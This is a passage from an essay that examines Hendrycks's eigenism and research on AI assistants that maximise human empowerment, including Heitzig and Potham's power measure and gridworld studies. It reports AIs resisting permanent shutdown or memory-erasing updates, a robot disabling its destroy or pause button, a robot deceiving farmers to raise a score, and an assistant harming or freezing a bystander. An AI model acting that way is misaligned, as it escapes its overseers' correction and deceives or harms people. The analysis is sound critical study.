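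Hendrycks bases all value on wellbeing, so his view is not quite self-expansion ethics. By his equation, an AI that spread its pattern across the galaxy through machines that felt nothing would have achieved nothing. But his view is a careful version of the widened self that Naess hoped for, and we can use it to calculate how much protection such a self would offer. In the example of cooperation and seizure, the stronger agent cooperated only if it gave the weaker one's gains more than half the weight of its own. If those gains are in wellbeing, Anna's AI, which shares 10 of its 20 private bits with her, would seize everything. It would cooperate if it shared about 14, so a closer relationship would protect Anna, but it would not protect a stranger.

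Copies would weaken even Anna's position. Suppose the company runs nine copies of her AI, and all of them remember her. Ten individuals now carry the shared history, so her share of it falls from 5 bits to 1, and her connectedness from about 0.05 to about 0.01. Neither she nor her friendship with the AI has changed, but she has become easier to replace. Hendrycks wants redundancy to have this effect on AIs, because it means that shutting down 999 of a thousand identical copies is no great loss, just as shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet* would leave the play intact. But redundancy then has the same effect on humans who share a history with the copies.

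The same arithmetic affects his argument against replacing humanity. Hendrycks considers adding *M* newcomers to a community of *N* people. If the newcomers share only generic information with the community, the change in value is approximately

(M / (N + M)) × (I / H) × (w_new − w_old)

where I/H is the share of the community's pattern that is generic. When the newcomers are barely happy AIs, w_new is lower than w_old and the change is negative, however many of them there are. This is a neat answer to those who think that enough slightly happy machines would outweigh us. But Faggella imagines successors with more bliss than humans have ever known. For them w_new is higher and the change is positive, and the formula sets no limit on how large it could be. Hendrycks denies that a mayor should sell a city's parks to run an AI that turns electricity into extreme pleasure, because the AI has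 no connection with the city. If it had even the thin connection of having learned the city's language, enough pleasure would justify the sale.

*Eigenism* is a work of philosophy, and the studies of model preferences that Hendrycks cites did not test whether a shared history makes an AI protect anyone. He expects an eigenist AI to accept the loss of a copy and to welcome updates that add skills and preserve its memories. But he says it would resist the permanent shutdown of every system connected with it, and any update that erased its memories or changed its core pattern. Developers would need to change that pattern if they discovered that a model had learned to value power for its own sake.

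## Can an AI be designed to expand human capabilities instead?

Faggella and Hendrycks begin with an AI that has a good of its own and ask where humans fit into that good. Designers could instead give an AI the goal of expanding what humans can do, so that its own abilities matter only as a means. Such an AI might not need to know what anyone wants. An ordinary assistant has to infer a person's goal from her behaviour and may get it wrong. If power helps with almost any goal, giving her more power will probably help her whatever her goal is.

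### Helping without knowing the goal

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey three laws, which tell them to protect humans, follow orders and preserve themselves. A real robot would have trouble applying these laws because it would first have to understand words like "harm". *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) proposes using empowerment for similar purposes. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. If a woman breaks her leg, her empowerment falls because she can reach fewer places. A robot that tries to keep her empowerment high therefore has a reason to prevent the accident, even if it has no concept of harm.

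*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) argued that an assistant could help people this way without inferring their goals or limiting their autonomy. Because empowerment is slow to calculate, the assistant instead simulates the person moving at random and measures how much her final positions vary. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), the helper learns to maximise the number of states that another agent can reach, for example by opening a door for it.

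Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, gave a mathematical reason to expect this to work. They assumed that the assistant knows nothing about the person's goals and treats all possible reward functions as equally likely. Under that assumption, they proved that raising a person's empowerment raises a lower limit on a squared measure of the reward she can expect over a long enough period. But the assumption is strong, because people care much more about some outcomes than others.

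### The door, the garden and the corridor

Rosa uses a wheelchair and is in her bedroom with the door shut. Beyond the door are the kitchen, the bathroom and the garden. Four more rooms are at the far end of the corridor, which is too narrow there for her chair. Her assistant can open the door, carry her to the garden without her chair, or open the door and widen the corridor. If she can reliably reach *n* places, her empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

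| Action | Places Rosa can then reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| Open the door | 4 | 2 bits |
| Carry her to the garden | 1 | 0 bits |
| Open the door and widen the corridor | 8 | 3 bits |

A measure of Rosa's options ranks widening the corridor first and carrying her no higher than doing nothing. But she may have no interest in the four extra rooms, and the building work would fill her home with dust. She may want to sit in the garden while the sun is out. Opening the door is enough for that if her arms are strong today, but she may prefer to be carried if they are tired.

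The ranking also depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. If widening the corridor takes all day and the assistant counts only the places Rosa can reach within an hour, opening the door comes first. Carrying her still ranks low, because the measure doesn't count getting someone where she wants to go.

### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next few lines of code. A long suggestion may start well and then make a decision the programmer wanted to make herself. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained large language models to write the predictable parts and stop before such decisions.

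They cut finished programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) after the cut. They trained the assistant to write the longest stretch of the original program, starting from the cut, for which the product of these probabilities stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next four tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

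The connection with empowerment is that a token carries little information about the rest of the program if anyone could have predicted it. In symbols, where I is the information that the next token gives about the later text and H is how unpredictable the token is,

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token)

So a programmer gives up little influence by letting the assistant write predictable tokens. But an unpredictable token may not matter either. It is hard to predict whether she will call a variable "total" or "sum", and her choice affects the text wherever the name appears again, but the program runs the same either way.

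Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with a language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. They compared their assistants with untrained ones, with and without a cap on length, and with others trained to write 10 tokens, 20 tokens or a random number. The model wrote correct programs most often with their assistants. The advantage varied in size, and one assistant more than doubled the success rate of its strongest competitor. The model playing the programmer had also written the training programs, which may have helped, but the method still beat the baseline when a different model took that role.

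They then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then with each of two assistants for 15 minutes, in random order. One assistant had the new training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
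| People who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

If people had no preference, the chance that 14 or more of the 18 would choose the trained assistant would be about 1.5 per cent. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance. People accepted a larger share of the trained assistant's suggestions, but it made fewer, so they accepted about 17 from it and about 21 from the other. They seem to have liked it mainly because it interrupted less and left them less to fix.

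This is good evidence that restraint makes an autocomplete tool more pleasant for this kind of problem. It is weaker evidence about capability, since the results don't show whether people could do more afterwards. Ellis and colleagues also suggest that future assistants could act for people whenever the next action is predictable. That needs more care than finishing a line of code, because a father may predictably read to his daughter every evening without wanting anyone to do it for him.

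### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Because empowerment takes no account of goals, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure of how many different goals a person can achieve. They define the power of a person *h* as

W(h) = log₂ Σ V(h, g)^ζ

where the sum is over her possible goals and V(h, g) is the probability that she achieves goal *g* if she has it. They then combine everyone's power at a given time into

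U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW(h)))^η

where the sum is over people. The robot tries to keep U high over the long run. It does not try to find out which goals people actually have.

| Design choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| A goal is an event, so V is a probability | Probabilities are comparable between people, and nobody can dominate by having enormous utilities |
| V allows for habits, mistakes and limited information | An option adds little power if the person can't use it well |
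| The person plans for the worst action that the robot's promises allow | The robot gains a reason to make promises she can rely on |
| ζ is above 1 | Reliable outcomes count for more than gambles |
| The logarithm | Power comes out in bits, and independent choices add up |
| ξ is at least 1 | The robot has a strong reason not to take away anyone's last choice |
| η is above 1 | The robot avoids giving people much less power at one time to give them more at another |
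| The robot favours high scores but does not always pick the highest | The measure probably misses something important, so pushing it to the limit is risky |

With ζ set at 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each leading to two different outcomes, she has log₂(4 × ½²) = 0 bits.

The measure also accounts for Rosa's tired arms better than a count of places does. If she has an even chance of reaching each of the other three places after the door opens, she scores log₂(1 + 3 × ¼), or about 0.8 bits. If the assistant also promises to carry her wherever she asks, she can reach all four places for certain and scores 2 bits. So the measure can favour asking Rosa where she wants to go, even though the assistant didn't know at the start.

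Heitzig and Potham tested the formula on a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and her goal. The robot had no information about the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the formula can produce a sensible sequence of actions, but the experiment included only one person, so it could not test how the robot shares power between people.

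### Too many options, and options nobody values

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many distinct options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot offers fewer because it accounts for people's mistakes. In one of their models, a person choosing from *k* options picks the one she wants with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. The table uses β = 2 and ζ = 2.

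| Options | Chance of picking the one she wants | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 2.58 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is roughly 6 here. Twenty options are hardly better than two. However, the formula penalizes a long menu only because people choose badly from it. If a diner always found the dish she wanted, the robot would keep adding dishes, even though she may hate reading twenty pages.

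Options that nobody values are harder to deal with. A man who can reach two goals, taking his medicine and eating dinner, has 1 bit of power, and he loses that bit if he loses access to the medicine. If the designers instead list dinner as 63 goals that differ only in the colour of the plate, his life is the same, but he now has 64 goals and 6 bits. Losing the medicine then reduces his power by only log₂(64/63), or about 0.02 bits.

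Heitzig and Potham hope to take the list of goals from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. This would probably put medicine on the list and leave most plate colours off. But the robot would then rely on information about human preferences after all, though not any individual's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), their revised version, also requires every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal, so the designers can group the plate colours together but can't ignore them.

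### Raising the score by manipulation

A robot that aims to increase human power may do so in ways that people would object to. Heitzig and Potham point out that it might give people false beliefs about each other. For example, four farmers share a pasture, and each would let his sheep overgraze it if he knew that the others were doing so. A robot could expand the farmers' capabilities by falsely telling each one that the others are holding back. If they all believe it, the pasture recovers and everyone can do more. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and what the robot expects. Someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large enough gain in power would still outweigh it.

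People might also come to depend on the robot. Rosa has 2 bits of power while her assistant carries her, but she may stop exercising her arms and then be unable to leave her bedroom if the robot breaks. One possible fix is to make the robot assume that it may at any time start acting at random, or even against human power. It would then have a reason to help her keep up her strength.

The off switch is the clearest example of how the AI's goal can work against the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. It will usually leave the pause button working, since a pause deprives people of its help only for a while. It will usually disable the destroy button, and enable it only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. If it considers its help important enough, it may disable the pause button too. Like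 an AI that wants its own growth, this one resists being switched off, but it does so because people would lose power.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases human power by their measure. But the robot estimates this increase using its own model of the world. People most need the button when that model is wrong, and then the estimate is unreliable too.

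### The person in the corridor

Homes and hospitals usually contain people besides the one an assistant is helping. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) simulated two people, a user and a bystander, on grids. An assistant learned to increase the user's options without knowing either person's goal. Both people wanted to reach the same marked square and could stand on it together, so they had no reason to compete.

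In one grid, boxes trapped the user in a corner. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing a box aside, but the box then blocked a narrow hallway that the bystander needed. The assistant could have pulled the box back, or helped the user just as much by moving out of the way without pushing anything. But only the user's options counted, so it had no reason to choose the harmless way.

Yang and colleagues tried four grids and four ways of measuring the user's options, including one from Du and colleagues and two from Franzmeyer and colleagues. The assistant harmed the bystander every time. When it could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did this more often as training went on.

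Yang and colleagues also generated 110 versions of the first grid with the key and the goals in different places. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. The results show that the harm doesn't require conflicting goals or a malicious assistant. They can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would harm bystanders in real buildings, because the researchers deliberately designed grids with bottlenecks.

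An obvious fix is to have the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user got less reward than before. In a hospital, the assistant would also need to know what every patient, visitor and nurse could do.

A plain sum still lets the assistant take 1 bit from a patient to give a nurse 2. Heitzig and Potham's formula is stricter. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each score −(½ + ½) = −1. (This leaves out η, which doesn't affect comparisons at a single moment.) If one of them drops to 0 bits, the score falls below −1 however much the other gains, so the assistant won't take away one person's only remaining choice to benefit the other.

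With three people this protection fails. Three people with 1 bit each score −1.5. If the robot takes one person's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the score improves to −(1 + ⅛ + ⅛) = −1.25. Heitzig and Potham's revised version gives a general rule: no gains to *k* others, who also start with 1 bit each, can justify taking a person's last bit if *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. For eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. At that level, the robot would attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power, much as Rawls's maximin does.

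### When someone gives up an option

People often choose to have fewer options. They sell houses, take vows and give their car keys to a friend before a party. How an AI should respond depends on whether it values human capability for its own sake or as a stand-in for preferences it doesn't know.

Most of this research treats capability as a stand-in for something else. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the human's reward, and Myers and colleagues' theorem is useful because it connects empowerment to reward. Heitzig and Potham call the ability to pursue diverse goals essential for wellbeing, which also makes it sound like a means. But a robot that maximises their formula has human power as its final goal, even if its designers wanted people to have power only for what they would do with it.

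Suppose Ines asks her AI assistant to sell a piano she no longer plays. Selling is worth 3 to her if she never wants to play again and −10 if she does. If the chance that she will is *q*, selling is worth 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* on average, which is positive when *q* is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent. An AI that values her options only as a stand-in for what she may later want will sell the piano if *q* is 10 per cent. If the AI also values the option to play at 4 for its own sake, it will favour keeping the piano even when *q* is zero.

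An AI could also value Ines's authority over her own life, which is different from valuing the number of things she can do.

| What the AI values | *q* is 10 per cent | *q* is 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences, with options as a stand-in | Sell | Try to keep the piano |
| Her options as an end | Try to keep the piano | Try to keep the piano |
| Her authority to decide | Sell | Warn her, then sell if she insists |

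The third answer seems best for a piano, because the piano belongs to Ines and she can understand the risk. It is also the only one of the three that lets her make a mistake. Sen's example of fasting doesn't settle the matter, because someone who fasts can start eating again whenever he likes, while Ines may not get her piano back.

Heitzig and Potham's robot can behave much like the third AI for a different reason. It counts selling the piano as one of Ines's possible goals, and she can't achieve that goal if the robot always refuses. So it commits to obeying her, but may ask her to confirm first. Suppose she gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. By the formula in their revised version, her discounted probability of achieving her goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958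 if it asks for two. It should therefore ask once and then obey.

Without the commitment, a robot that hears her order compares a future in which she can still play or sell the piano with one in which the piano is gone. She has more options in the first, so the robot has a reason to keep asking whether she is sure.

An AI could instead learn which options matter to a person. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving each possible goal a weight and changing the weights as the robot learns. Suppose Rosa's assistant has no time to widen the corridor and can't promise to carry her later. It must choose between opening the door, which gives her an even chance of reaching each of the other three places, and carrying her to the garden. If it squares each probability and divides the remaining weight equally among the other places, it should carry her once it is more than 40 per cent confident that she wants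 the garden. As its confidence approaches 100 per cent, it stops protecting her other options and becomes an ordinary assistant that can be wrong about what she wants.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, warns that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens users in the long run. For example, a student may be delighted with an assistant that writes all his essays. A measure of capability is useful here, even as a proxy, because it gives the assistant a reason to consider whether he will be able to write one himself next year.

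It is less useful when someone wants to have fewer options. A man who gambles may ask his assistant to block every betting site permanently, so that he can't give in on a bad night. If the assistant values his options as an end, it has a reason to leave one site open. If it values them as a stand-in, it should notice that, unlike Ines with her piano, he isn't giving up the option for the sake of something else. He wants to lose the option itself, so an assistant that kept it open for his benefit would have misunderstood him.
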